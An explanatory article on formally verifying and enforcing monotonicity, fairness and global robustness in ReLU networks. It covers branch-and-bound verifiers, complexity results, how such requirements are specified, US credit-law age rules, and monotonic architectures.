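Banerjee and colleagues use a network with two ReLU units to show what each step adds. The two inputs are (14, 11) and (11, 14), and an attacker may shift each coordinate by up to 6 but must apply the same shift to both inputs. The aim is to prove that no such shift is a universal adversarial perturbation, which is a single change that makes a network misclassify every one of several inputs. A method succeeds if its lower bound reaches 0.

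| Information used | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Each copy analysed separately | −13.25 and −31.44, one for each input |
| Relation between the two inputs | −5.306 |
| Also the relation between each layer and the next | −1.564 |
| Also the differences at each ReLU | 0 |

Only the last method proves the property. The two inputs differ by exactly (3, −3) for every shift. The first method does not use this fact, and the second uses it at the input but loses it in the hidden layers.

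RaVeN is sound but incomplete. It usually confines each input to a small box around a known point, so a monotonicity proof typically covers only that neighbourhood rather than every possible applicant.

### Splitting neurons or splitting differences

When an incomplete verifier cannot decide whether a property holds, it can divide the problem and try again, a procedure called branch and bound. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole problem and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise, it uses the bounds to find a pair of inputs that might violate the property and runs the real network on both. If the pair violates the property, the verifier has disproved it. If not, the bounds were too loose, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases and repeats the procedure on each. Each case adds an assumption that makes its bounds tighter.

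Verifiers of a single network usually split on one ReLU unit, treating positive and negative inputs to the unit as separate cases. The unit is linear in each case, so it no longer needs approximate bounds. *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024) applied such single-neuron splits to universal adversarial perturbations.

SABRE, the verifier in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, splits differences instead. It picks a neuron and considers separately the cases where its input is larger in the first copy and where it is larger in the second. Each case falls under one of the last two rows of the ReLU table, so the verifier no longer needs the loose pair of lines. In the one-neuron example, a difference of d = 0 then gives an output difference of exactly 0. On the paper's tiny example network, one single-neuron split narrows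 the bounds on the output difference to [−0.15, 0.15], while one difference split narrows them to [−0.067, 0.15].

The order of the splits matters too. Trying every candidate split would take too long, so SABRE estimates how much each one would tighten the final bound. It gets these estimates from the dual of its optimisation problem, a companion problem whose value is a sum with separate terms for each neuron.

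The researchers tested SABRE on 817 global robustness problems. Of these, 230 came from ACAS Xu and the rest from image classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. These datasets are standard in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. The original benchmarks typically target local robustness, so the researchers had to formulate the problems over pairs of inputs themselves.

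Every method ran RaVeN first and started splitting only where RaVeN failed. The table compares SABRE with two baselines that split single neurons. ClasIS chooses splits based on each copy separately, while DualIS accounts for the differences between copies. Times are the average percentage of the time limit used on problems that at least one of the three methods solved. A timeout counts as 100%.

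| Benchmark | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by ClasIS | Added by DualIS | Time: SABRE / ClasIS / DualIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 | 9 | 34% / 88% / 89% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 23 | 27 | 31% / 79% / 73% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 6 | 8 | 71% / 89% / 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 28 | 31 | 75% / 72% / 69% |
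| GTSRB | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 | 23 | 51% / 61% / 67% |
| Total | 817 | 115 | 204 | 93 | 98 | |

The time limit was seven minutes for ACAS Xu, ten for MNIST, and between half an hour and two hours for the other two. SABRE added about twice as many solved problems as either baseline. When it chose its difference splits at random, it added only 116, so much of the gain comes from choosing the splits well. ClasIS imitates RABBit's splitting strategy, but RABBit itself handles a different property and could not be run for comparison. The results therefore favour splitting differences over splitting neurons on these problems, but they do not show that SABRE is better than RABBit.

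CIFAR-10 is the exception. When the two images could differ by at most one brightness level per pixel, SABRE added 5 solved problems and each baseline added 16. At three levels, SABRE added 8 and each baseline added 4. The researchers explain that small input differences already give narrow bounds, so splitting them gains little. They also note that the CIFAR-10 network has many more neurons that could be either on or off.

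Even with SABRE, 498 of the 817 problems remained unsolved. The image problems are also less global than the property's name implies, because both images must lie in a small box around a seed image. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the box extends only 2 to 12 brightness levels in each direction. A proof therefore covers all close pairs inside the box, but not the rest of the image space. Only the ACAS Xu problems use the benchmark's full operating ranges.

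More time would not solve every remaining problem, because SABRE is incomplete. The loan model shows why splitting differences may not be enough. Suppose a second unit adds back what the first one subtracts:

i − d + 2y − 3 · ReLU(i − 45) + 3 · ReLU(i − 45)

The two units cancel, so the score is always i − d + 2y and the model is monotonic in income. But if incomes can lie on either side of 45,000, the difference bounds place each unit's change anywhere between 0 and t. The bounds treat the two changes as independent, so they allow the first to be t and the second 0, and the score could then fall by 2t. Splitting on the direction of the differences doesn't help, because the second applicant earns more and every direction is already known. Splitting the neurons would settle the question, because once the verifier assumes that each applicant earns above or below 45,000, every unit is linear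 and the two cancel exactly.

### What checking costs in the worst case

Wurm's September 2026 preprint proves that checking monotonicity or counterfactual fairness is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, like checking fixed output bounds. These checks are no harder than the bounds problem because, once the on-off pattern of the units in both copies of the network is fixed, each copy is linear, and linear programming can find a violating pair or rule one out for that pattern. The second copy makes the pattern longer, but "for all x and all x′" is still a single "for all" over a longer list of numbers.

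The complexity does rise when a question combines "there is" with "for all". Detecting a backdoor, for example, means deciding whether there is a small patch that forces a chosen class on all images that carry it. Wurm proves that this problem lies one level higher in the standard hierarchy of complexity classes when the patch's pixels can take only finitely many values.

Wurm uses logical formulas to show that monotonicity is no easier than the bounds problem. Each formula consists of clauses like "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. No known method answers this quickly for every formula. Wurm turns a formula with m clauses into a ReLU network that counts satisfied clauses, with inputs of 1 for true and 0 for false. An input with fractional values never scores higher than the true-false choice it rounds to.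 Subtracting m − 1 from the count and applying a ReLU gives a network g(z) that is 0 everywhere if the formula cannot be satisfied, but reaches 1 if it can.

Wurm then adds an input t between 0 and 1 and builds the network

M(z, t) = ReLU(g(z) − t)

M is monotonic if it never falls as t rises. If the formula cannot be satisfied, g(z) is always 0, so M is always 0 and therefore monotonic. If the formula can be satisfied, some z has g(z) = 1, and for that z, M falls from 1 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 1. A fast method for checking monotonicity would therefore also quickly decide whether a formula can be satisfied. The construction for counterfactual fairness uses the same g, but treats t as the protected attribute and replaces it with 1 − t. The predicted class can change only if the formula can be satisfied.

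Wurm credits the monotonicity result for ReLU networks to earlier work on checking rules extracted from neural networks. That work covered a more general kind of monotonicity, in which the order on inputs need not follow a single feature. Wurm adds a proof that uses only ReLU units. The construction also extends to networks with sigmoid activations, for which the problem is at least as hard.

Relational properties are harder to specify than robustness around a known input because they require choosing which pairs of inputs to compare and what relation their outputs must satisfy. Worst-case complexity does not explain this difficulty. A monotonicity requirement that omits "all else equal" leads to the same kind of computation as a correct one, and the verifier cannot detect the omission.

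Problems with the same worst-case complexity can still have different running times in practice. A product network has twice as many units, and a larger set of inputs leaves more of them undecided between on and off. One SABRE experiment varied the share of input features that could be perturbed, with 45 problems at each setting. When the share rose from an eighth to all of the features, the average number of undecided units rose from 17 to 406 out of 2,068, and the number of problems SABRE solved fell from 41 to 24. Local robustness usually takes less computation to check, partly because its input regions are small and partly because it involves only one run.

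### Enforcing the property instead

Designers can also guarantee a property in advance, as the GloRo Net does for global robustness, but they must still state the right property. SMiLE, a method from 2025, enforces relational properties over the whole input domain but loses some accuracy. Wurm considers building the property into a network a reasonable response to the complexity results, because the network's structure then satisfies it automatically, which avoids a potentially very long check.

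## What must a monotonicity requirement say?

A designer must make five choices before a verifier can check the requirement "a higher income must not lower the credit score". The table gives one possible set of choices for the loan model.

| Choice | Answer for the loan model |
|---|---|
| Which features may change | income |
| Which direction counts as better | upwards |
| What stays equal | debt and years in the job |
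| Which inputs the requirement covers | incomes up to 200,000, debts up to 100,000, up to 40 years in the job |
| What must not get worse | the approve score, as opposed to the decision or the applicant's place in a ranking |

### One feature, then several

Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, split the input into the feature of interest, z, and all the other features, x. Their formula is:

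for all x, all z and all δ > 0: f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z)

The same x appears on both sides, so "all else equal" is part of the formula. Wurm's definition also applies only to pairs of inputs that both lie in a stated domain. Wherever the score has a slope in z, the requirement means that slope is never negative. The loan model fails because its slope in income is −2 above 45,000.

The ≥ sign permits a flat score, so a network that ignores income meets the requirement. Strict monotonicity, which replaces ≥ with >, would exclude that network but also many sensible ones. ReLU units output zero over whole ranges of inputs, which can make the score flat there, and a lender may want extra income to stop raising the score beyond some level.

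For some features, the required direction depends on the feature's value. Very low and very high body temperatures are both dangerous, so a medical model needs one requirement below the normal range and the opposite one above it.

To cover several features at once, a designer can sort them into a group U, where more is better, a group L, where less is better, and a group E, which must stay equal. The input x′ then ranks at least as high as x, written x ⪯ x′, if

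x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every i in U, x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ for every i in L, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every i in E

The requirement then has the general form that Seshia and colleagues gave, limited to a domain D:

for all x and x′ in D: if x ⪯ x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

In the loan model, income and years in the job belong in U and debt belongs in L. The ranking is a partial order, meaning it leaves some pairs unranked. An applicant with more income than Ada but more debt ranks neither above nor below her, so either may get the higher score.

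If D is a box, the combined requirement is equivalent to a separate requirement for each feature in U and L, because x can be changed into x′ one feature at a time, and no step lowers the score. This argument works only if every intermediate file lies in D, which is not always true when features depend on one another.

### A definition that leaves out "all else equal"

The monotonicity example by Boetius and Leue, which omits the condition that the other features match, requires that output j not rise when feature i rises. In the notation used here, it reads:

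for all x and x′ in D: if x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ, then fⱼ(x′) ≤ fⱼ(x)

Two lines prove that a network can pass only if output j depends on feature i alone. Take any two inputs with the same value of feature i:

x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ, so fⱼ(x′) ≤ fⱼ(x)

xᵢ ≥ x′ᵢ, so fⱼ(x) ≤ fⱼ(x′)

The two outputs are therefore equal, whatever the other features are.

The preprint and the October 2023 workshop proceedings version both contain this formula and a generator network with the same fault. Boetius and Leue almost certainly intended the usual property, since their fairness example requires all the other features to be equal. Adding the condition x′ₖ = xₖ for every k other than i fixes the formula.

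This mistake makes the requirement too strict, which is less dangerous than making it too weak. Any network that passes is still monotonic in feature i. A useful network fails, but the verifier returns a counterexample pair, and a designer who sees that the two applicants have different debts can spot the problem. The error is harder to notice when a requirement covers too few pairs, because the verifier may report a proof.

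### Comparisons that change two features

Credit data often contain several counts of late payments. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* uses a public dataset with separate counts for payments 30–59, 60–89, and 90 or more days late. A lender would expect the predicted probability of default to rise with each count. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) calls this individual monotonicity.

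A lender would also expect a longer delay to be at least as bad as a shorter one. But when a payment that is 80 days late becomes 90 days late, one count falls by one and another rises by one. The requirements on single features don't apply, because two features have changed. The partial order above doesn't rank the two files either, because a rise in either count is bad and here one rises while the other falls.

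The missing requirement is called strong pairwise monotonicity. Let b be the number of payments 60–89 days late, c the number at least 90 days late, and p the predicted probability of default. With everything else equal,

p(b, c + 1) ≥ p(b + 1, c) for all b and c

A weaker version requires this only when b = c. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023) also draws this distinction. An invented model shows why the weaker version is not enough. The first payment at least 90 days late adds 10 risk points, and each later one adds 2. The first payment 60–89 days late adds 5 points, and each later one adds 1. When the two counts are equal, another longer delay adds more points than another shorter one, so the model passes the weaker version.

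A customer with one late payment in each group has 15 risk points. If she lets the shorter delay pass 90 days, she has two payments in the longer group and only 12 points, so paying later improves her rating. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) warns of this incentive and reports a model that met the individual and weak pairwise requirements but violated the strong pairwise one for customers with more than one late payment.

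A more general kind of order covers all these cases. Wurm describes earlier work in which a designer supplies a matrix A and compares two inputs when Ax ≤ Ax′, which means that several weighted sums of features must not fall. With a for the number of payments 30–59 days late, three sums are enough:

c ≤ c′

b + c ≤ b′ + c′

a + b + c ≤ a′ + b′ + c′

These sums count the payments that are at least 90, at least 60 and at least 30 days late. When the customer's second payment passes 90 days, the first sum rises and the other two stay the same, so her new file ranks as worse and her predicted risk must not fall. To keep income i equal, the designer adds both i ≤ i′ and −i ≤ −i′.

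### Score, class and rank

A monotonic score does not guarantee a monotonic decision. Suppose a network has one input x and two outputs, x for "approve" and 2x − 1 for "refuse", and the higher output determines the decision. The approve score always rises with x, but the refuse score rises faster and is higher once x exceeds 1. An applicant with x = 0.5 is therefore approved, with scores of 0.5 and 0, while an applicant with x = 2 is refused, with scores of 2 and 3.

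This network even satisfies Wurm's definition, which requires every output to stay level or rise. That definition suits a network with a single output, or one whose outputs all measure something good, but not a network with one output for approval and another for refusal.

If the decision is what matters, the designer should require it directly:

for all x and x′ in D: if x ⪯ x′ and argmax f(x) = approve, then argmax f(x′) = approve

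A sufficient condition is that the approve score's lead over the refuse score never falls. In the example the lead is 1 − x, which does fall. For several ordered classes, such as "refuse", "refer to a loan officer" and "approve", it is enough that each class's lead over every lower class never falls. The class that wins at x then still has at least as high a score as every lower class at x′, so no lower class can overtake it. (Ties must go to the higher class.)

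Using probabilities instead of scores solves the problem only for two classes. There, softmax gives a probability that depends only on the lead. With three classes, a class can gain probability and still lose:

| Class | Probability at x | Probability at x′ |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 40% | 45% |
| Refuse | 35% | 50% |
| Refer to a loan officer | 25% | 5% |

The probability of approval has risen, but the decision has changed from approval to refusal.

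A score can also fall without changing the decision, as with the two debt-free applicants in the loan model who both got the loan. A bank could accept this if it only approves or refuses loans, but not if it also uses the score to set the interest rate, because the higher earner would pay more.

Rankings need their own requirement, that improving an item must not move it down the ranking. If a network scores each item separately, a monotonic score is enough to guarantee this. Improving one item cannot lower its score and does not change the other items' scores, so the number of items scored above it cannot grow.

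This reasoning fails if the network reads the whole list and lets one item affect another's score. Suppose a shop ranks two products. Product A's score is its customer rating, r. Product B is cheaper, and the network has learned that shoppers notice cheap products more when a highly rated one is next to them, so B's score is 2r − 4. When A's rating rises from 3 to 5, its score also rises from 3 to 5, but B's score rises from 2 to 6, so A drops to second place. The designer must instead require that A's lead over every other item never falls as A's rating rises.

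### When "all else equal" describes nobody

Suppose a lender gives a network an applicant's income i, debt d and debt-to-income ratio r = d/i. For anyone with debts, income cannot change while debt and the ratio both stay the same. For example, if an applicant's income rises from 40,000 to 50,000 and her debt stays at 20,000, her ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

The result of verification then depends on the domain. If the domain is a box that allows any combination of the three numbers, the verifier compares applicants who cannot exist. For example, the score −0.2i − 100r falls as income rises with the ratio fixed, so the verifier reports a violation. But the real applicant's score rises from −58 to −50, because her ratio falls. The score also rises with income for every other real applicant with a debt of at least 20 and an income of at most 100.

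If the domain contains only consistent files, three separate one-feature requirements are instead too weak. Among applicants with debts, no two files differ in just one of the three features, so every network passes. The partial order works better because it can compare files that differ in several features. With income in U and both debt and ratio in L, the files (40, 20, 0.5) and (50, 20, 0.4) are comparable, so their scores must be in the right order.

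A designer can also state the requirement over the underlying facts instead of the network's inputs. If u stands for an applicant's income, debt and years in the job, and φ(u) for the features that the lender computes from them, the requirement is:

for all u and u′: if u′ has at least the income of u, and the same debt and years, then f(φ(u)) ≤ f(φ(u′))

This avoids impossible applicants, but the verifier must now analyse φ as well. A ratio involves division, which a ReLU network can only approximate.

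A monotonicity requirement sometimes fails to express what the designer means. Suppose a model adds two points for each year in the current job and subtracts three for each year of age. It is monotonic in years in the job, because with age equal, more years always give more points. But an applicant who stays in the same job and reapplies a year later scores one point lower, so the model penalises them for staying. If the designer objects to this, the requirement must compare files in which age and years in the job rise together.

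Categories can cause a similar problem. Wang and Gupta suggest turning each category into a yes/no feature and constraining the score on that feature. Suppose salaried, self-employed and unemployed each have a feature, and exactly one is "yes" in any valid file. Changing "salaried" from no to yes with the other two fixed never turns one valid file into another. A model that gives 1 point for being salaried and 5 for being unemployed therefore satisfies the constraint, yet it ranks unemployed applicants higher. To rule this out, the designer has to compare files in which one feature changes to "yes" and another changes to "no".

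### When the data contradict the intended direction

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several methods for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Low-risk patients could take antibiotics at home, and high-risk patients would go to hospital. One method learned readable rules, including the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk. Caruana (2017), who worked on the study, explained that the pattern in the data was real. Doctors considered pneumonia very dangerous for people with asthma, so they treated these patients aggressively and often admitted them to intensive care. The patients also tended to seek help sooner. Neural networks were the most accurate method, but the researchers judged them unsafe to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead.

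We can require that asthma never lower the predicted risk, but this constraint cannot supply information that the data lack. Suppose a model uses only asthma to predict deaths among 1,000 patients. Of the 900 without asthma, 99 die (11%), and of the 100 with asthma, 1 dies (1%). An unconstrained model predicts these two rates. Under the constraint, the best fit is a single rate of 10% for everybody, since 100 of the 1,000 patients die.

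The constrained model is an improvement because it no longer predicts that asthma lowers risk. But it predicts that asthma makes no difference, although doctors had good reason to think these patients would be in much more danger without intensive treatment. Requiring strict monotonicity would hardly help, since an increase of a thousandth of a percentage point would satisfy it. A better estimate requires evidence about what happens to such patients under ordinary care, or a doctor's judgement about how much risk to add.

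The constraint is right for some uses of the prediction and wrong for others. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, argues that the original kind of model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients fare under the care they receive, and asthma patients fare better. A doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know the risk without that care. Caruana's list of suspicious patterns also includes lower predicted risk for patients with heart disease, chest pain or an obstructed airway. The slides propose a monotonicity constraint to fix the model's predictions for people over 100.

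### The ethical case

Wang and Gupta argue that some violations of monotonicity are wrong even when the model is accurate. They hold that a model should not penalise people for good attributes, such as job experience or paying bills early. They also hold that a model may favour the less fortunate when other relevant features are equal, for example by giving a sicker patient higher priority for a transplant.

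They call this approach deontological, meaning that it judges conduct by rules rather than results. Most work on fairness in machine learning had instead compared results across groups. Unlike individual fairness, monotonicity allows unequal treatment as long as it runs in the right direction, which somebody still has to choose. A bank may want a higher income to help an applicant, while a scholarship fund may want it to count against them.

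Their experiments show that ordinary training can easily break these rules. They trained a neural network on 19,064 law students to predict from grades and an admission test (the LSAT) who would pass the bar exam. Among students with a test score of 15, the network rated those with a grade average of 2.7 more likely to pass than those with 3.5. Few students in the data had such combinations, and the network had probably fitted noise. A model with monotonicity constraints had almost the same test accuracy, 94.97% against 94.89%. However, this is a weak test of whether the constraints reduce accuracy, because about 95% of the students passed and a model could do nearly as well by predicting that everyone would.

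The second experiment used data on 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card users. An unconstrained model predicted a lower risk of default for people five or six months behind on their bills than for those two or three months behind. Only 122 people in the training data were three or more months behind. Constraining the model removed this reversal. Accuracy stayed at about 81.6% with two features but fell from 82.0% to 80.9% with all 24. Wang and Gupta attribute the drop to chance, since accuracy on the training data barely changed. The drop amounts to about 70 more errors among the 6,000 people in the test set, and a single split of the data is not enough to tell whether chance explains it.

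The third experiment ranked school projects for donors and favoured poorer schools. The model scored each project separately, so a monotonic score was enough to make the ranking monotonic. With 28 features, the constraints left its ranking accuracy unchanged. They also reduced the largest gap in favour of richer schools from 0.75 to 0.26 percentage points.

That reduction is not guaranteed in general. A model can favour poorer schools in every individual comparison and still fund richer schools more often overall, an instance of Simpson's paradox. Here is an invented example with two states:

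| | Poorer schools | Richer schools |
|---|---|---|
| Funding rate in state A | 90% | 80% |
| Funding rate in state B | 30% | 20% |
| Share of these schools in state A | 10% | 90% |
| Overall funding rate | 36% | 74% |

Wang and Gupta limit the overall gap by proving that the richer schools' average is at most C times the poorer schools' average. Each combination of the other features has a frequency among richer schools and a frequency among poorer ones, and C is the largest ratio of the first to the second. In the example, state A contains 90% of the richer schools and 10% of the poorer ones, so C is 9. The limit is 9 × 36%, or 324%, which excludes nothing. The limit is useful only when the two groups are similar in their other features.

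Conversely, equal averages do not limit how much a model can violate monotonicity, because it can penalise poorer schools in one state and compensate in another. Wang and Gupta therefore present their constraints as one tool among several. They also note that the method does not apply directly to photographs, voice recordings or addresses, which have no natural order.

### Age in US credit law

United States law contains a requirement close to monotonicity. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lets lenders use age in a statistically sound credit scoring system, provided that an elderly applicant's age "is not assigned a negative factor or value". According to the official commentary in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a system that awards points by age group must give applicants aged 62 or older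 at least as many points as the most favoured younger group.

The wording of the age rule matches the Code of Federal Regulations (2012). Amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026, but the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists three changes, none of which concerns this rule.

For a network that reads age directly, a natural translation is:

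for all x, all ages a ≥ 62 and all ages b < 62: f(x, a) ≥ f(x, b)

This rule is weaker than monotonicity in age. Suppose a lender gives 5 points to applicants under 30, 20 points to those aged 30–44, 15 to those aged 45–61, and 20 to everyone older. The points fall at 45, so the system satisfies the rule without being monotonic. If the oldest group got 18 points, it would still do better than the group just below it, but the system would break the rule because applicants aged 30–44 get 20.

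The formula is also stricter than the regulation in one respect. Some lenders use separate scorecards for different ages, such as one for applicants in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else. Under the CFPB commentary, this system does not score the age of elderly applicants, because the second card covers a wide range of ages. Yet the two cards can give the same facts different weights, so a 70-year-old may score lower than a 25-year-old with an otherwise identical file. A verifier using the formula would report this as a violation, although it is not one under the commentary. If a lender instead had a narrow card for elderly applicants, the commentary would require the lender not to count their age against them "as a class", a requirement that applies to the group rather than to every pair of applicants.

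A network can also satisfy the formula and still give older applicants lower scores on average, because other features change with age. Income, for example, often falls at retirement. The amended regulation states that the Act has no "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. It still prohibits lenders from intentionally using neutral criteria as proxies for protected characteristics. The National Fair Housing Alliance challenged the amendments in a complaint filed on 27 May 2026, arguing that removing liability for such effects contradicts fifty years of law (NFHA, 2026).

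## How is a network made monotonic, or proved to be?

A designer can make a network monotonic by choosing an architecture that cannot violate the requirement, whatever weights it learns. Alternatively, the designer can train an ordinary network and then prove that it is monotonic, or correct its outputs while it is in use. Penalising violations during training, an idea from the 1990s, does not guarantee monotonicity. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, point out that such penalties usually apply only to samples from the dataset, so the network may not be monotonic elsewhere.

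### Non-negative weights

The oldest monotonic architecture uses only non-negative weights. If one input rises and the others stay the same, no unit in the first layer can fall, because multiplying by non-negative weights, adding the results and applying ReLU cannot turn an increase into a decrease. The same holds for each later layer in turn, so the output cannot fall either.

Most networks also have input features with no required direction. Only the first layer receives the features directly, so only its weights need to treat them differently. *Data-driven particle dynamics* (2025) describes the rule used in a 2023 design by Runje and Shankaranarayana. For each trained weight w in the first layer, the network uses |w| if the output must not fall as the feature rises, −|w| if the output must not rise, and w if the feature has no required direction. All later layers use non-negative weights.

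The designer can extend this method to comparisons that change several features by choosing suitable inputs. For late payments, the inputs can be the number of payments at least 30 days late, the number at least 60 days late and the number at least 90 days late, with non-negative weights on all three. The predicted risk then cannot fall when a payment becomes 90 days late.

A ReLU network with non-negative weights can express only convex functions, which is a serious drawback. A convex function of income has a slope that never decreases as income rises. The network is limited in this way because ReLU is convex, and applying ReLU to a convex function, or adding convex functions with non-negative weights, gives another convex function.

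Suppose a lender wants the score to be min(i, 45), where i is income in thousands, so that it rises by one point per thousand up to 45,000 and then stays level. A convex function's value at 45 is at most the average of its values at 0 and 90. If a convex network is never off by more than e points, its value at 45 is at least 45 − e, and that average is at most 22.5 + e. So e is at least 11.25, and more training data or more units cannot bring the error below that.

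Non-negative weights also restrict how the score can depend on features with no required direction, such as age. If later layers have only non-negative weights, the score is convex in age too, so a 45-year-old can never score higher than both a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old with otherwise identical files.

### Architectures without the convexity limit

One way to avoid convexity is to replace ReLU with an S-shaped activation such as the sigmoid, which levels off at both ends. Sartor and colleagues point out that training slows where the curve is nearly flat, and that the network's output is bounded, so it cannot continue a trend beyond the data.

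Min-max networks, which date from 1998, use piecewise linear functions instead. The first layer computes weighted sums with non-negative weights on the monotonic features and divides them into groups. The network takes the maximum within each group and then the minimum of those maxima. Both operations preserve order, and the minimum allows the slope to decrease as the input grows. For example, if one group contains only the sum i and another only the constant 45, the network computes exactly min(i, 45).

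At almost every input, a single formula determines a min-max network's output, so one training example adjusts only that formula. Igel's 2024 version replaces the abrupt minimum and maximum with smooth ones. *Learning Monotonic Probabilities with a Generative Cost Model* (2025) reports that both versions remain effective.

Deep lattice networks, from 2017, learn tables of values. Suppose a table gives these scores:

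| | Short time in job | Long time in job |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 10 | 20 |
| High income | 40 | 70 |

For applicants in between, the network takes a weighted average of the four corners, which is 35 in the middle. Raising income shifts weight from the upper row to the lower one, so the score is monotonic in income because 40 ≥ 10 and 70 ≥ 20. Training must preserve such inequalities. A table over 20 features would need more than a million corners, so deep lattice networks combine many small tables with linear layers and one-dimensional curves. Companies have used lattice methods in production ranking systems, according to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026).

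Runje and Shankaranarayana's design returns to non-negative weights but varies the activation across units. Some units use ReLU, others use its reflection, and a third group uses a bounded activation. The reflection, −ReLU(−z), equals min(0, z) and is flat for positive inputs instead of negative ones. It makes the capped score easy to express, as 45 + min(0, i − 45). *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) notes that the design adds no trainable parameters.

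Nolte and colleagues (2023) instead limit how fast the network can change. If the output of a network g changes by at most K per unit of feature xᵢ, then

f(x) = g(x) + K · xᵢ

is monotonic in xᵢ, because the slope of g is never below −K. In the loan model, the slope in income is 1 or −2, so K is 2, and adding 2i makes the slopes 3 and 0. In practice, the extra term is present during training, so g can learn to offset it, and f can have any slope from 0 to 2K. Sartor and colleagues object that the method relies on very specific activations.

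### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Sartor and colleagues prove that ReLU can work without a mixture of activations if the weights are non-positive instead of non-negative. One layer of non-positive weights reverses the order of its inputs, and a second layer restores it. The capped score is now

45 − ReLU(45 − i)

The weights on i and on the ReLU are both −1, and the result is monotonic but not convex. With four such layers, a network can approximate any monotonic function. They also prove that Runje and Shankaranarayana's third group of activations is unnecessary.

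Training with non-positive weights is sensitive to their starting values. If all the inputs are positive and the added constants start at zero, every unit in the first layer outputs 0 and the network cannot start learning. Sartor and colleagues therefore let each weight have either sign and choose the activation to match. A positive weight w contributes w · ReLU(x), and a negative one contributes w · ReLU(−x). Both contributions are monotonic, because ReLU(−x) falls as x rises and the negative weight reverses that. Training can then use an ordinary optimiser and starting values.

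In *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) put a trainable curve on each connection, which an engineer can plot to see what the connection does. Each curve is a spline, made of short polynomial pieces, and it rises if its coefficients are in increasing order. They ensure this order by adding an exponential, which is always positive, to each coefficient to get the next. MonoKAN is an earlier design of this kind, but its parameters have to be corrected during training to keep them within a permitted range.

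These architectures guarantee only monotonicity, whereas *SMiLE* (2025) can also enforce fairness and robustness. But monotonicity can reduce the computation needed for other proofs. On a box of inputs, a function that rises in every feature is largest at the corner where all the features are highest, so one run of the network gives an upper bound for the whole box.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use this to prove that systems such as traffic networks never reach an unsafe state. They train a monotonic network as a certificate, a function that separates the system's starting states from the unsafe ones and stays low as the system evolves. Because the systems also preserve order, checks at the boundaries of finitely many cells can replace dense sampling. One of the systems they certified has 13,659 state variables.

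### Finding the smallest slope

An ordinary ReLU network divides its input space into regions and applies a separate linear formula in each. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues counted 91 regions for a network with only two inputs and 20 hidden units in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021). If the domain is a box, the network is monotonic in a feature exactly when its slope in that feature is at least zero in every region. A slope can be computed at a single input, so a verifier can prove this relational property without a product network.

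Xu and colleagues visit the regions one by one. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, instead search for the smallest slope anywhere in the domain. A network with one hidden layer has the form

f(x) = a₁ · ReLU(s₁) + … + aₙ · ReLU(sₙ)

where each s is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. If wᵢ is the weight on income in sᵢ, the slope in income is

z₁a₁w₁ + … + zₙaₙwₙ

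with zᵢ = 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off. Minimising this sum is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers.

The program also has to exclude on-off patterns that no input produces. If sᵢ lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, two constraints are enough:

sᵢ ≤ u · zᵢ and sᵢ ≥ l · (1 − zᵢ)

The first forces zᵢ to be 1 when sᵢ is positive, and the second forces it to be 0 when sᵢ is negative.

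Here is an invented network with two units, where x is income and y is debt, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

f(x, y) = 2 · ReLU(x − y + 0.5) − 3 · ReLU(x − y)

| Units on | Where | Slope in income |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | x below y − 0.5 | 0 |
| First only | x between y − 0.5 and y | 2 |
| Both | x above y | −1 |
| Second only | nowhere | (−3) |

The smallest slope is −1, so the network is not monotonic. For an applicant without debts, raising income from 0.5 to 1 lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.

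Replacing the 3 with a 2 fixes the network. The slopes are then 0, 2 and 0, none of which is negative, so the proof succeeds. Without the two constraints, a verifier would still report a smallest slope of −2, from the pattern in the last row. The corrected network has a negative weight and computes a non-convex function, which a ReLU network limited to non-negative weights could not express.

Solvers save time by first letting each z take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a lower bound on the smallest slope. A bound of zero or more proves monotonicity immediately. For the corrected network, the bound is −4/3, reached at x = y with z₁ = 1/3 and z₂ = 1, so the solver has to consider the on and off cases separately.

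### Dividing a deep network

In a deeper network, the slope is a sum over all paths from the feature to the output, and a path counts only if all its units are on. The sum therefore contains products of the z variables, which makes the problem nonlinear. Replacing each product with a new variable makes it linear again, but a network with three hidden layers of 20 units each has 8,000 paths from the feature to the output. Liu and colleagues say that solvers cannot handle a network of this size in a reasonable time, such as an hour.

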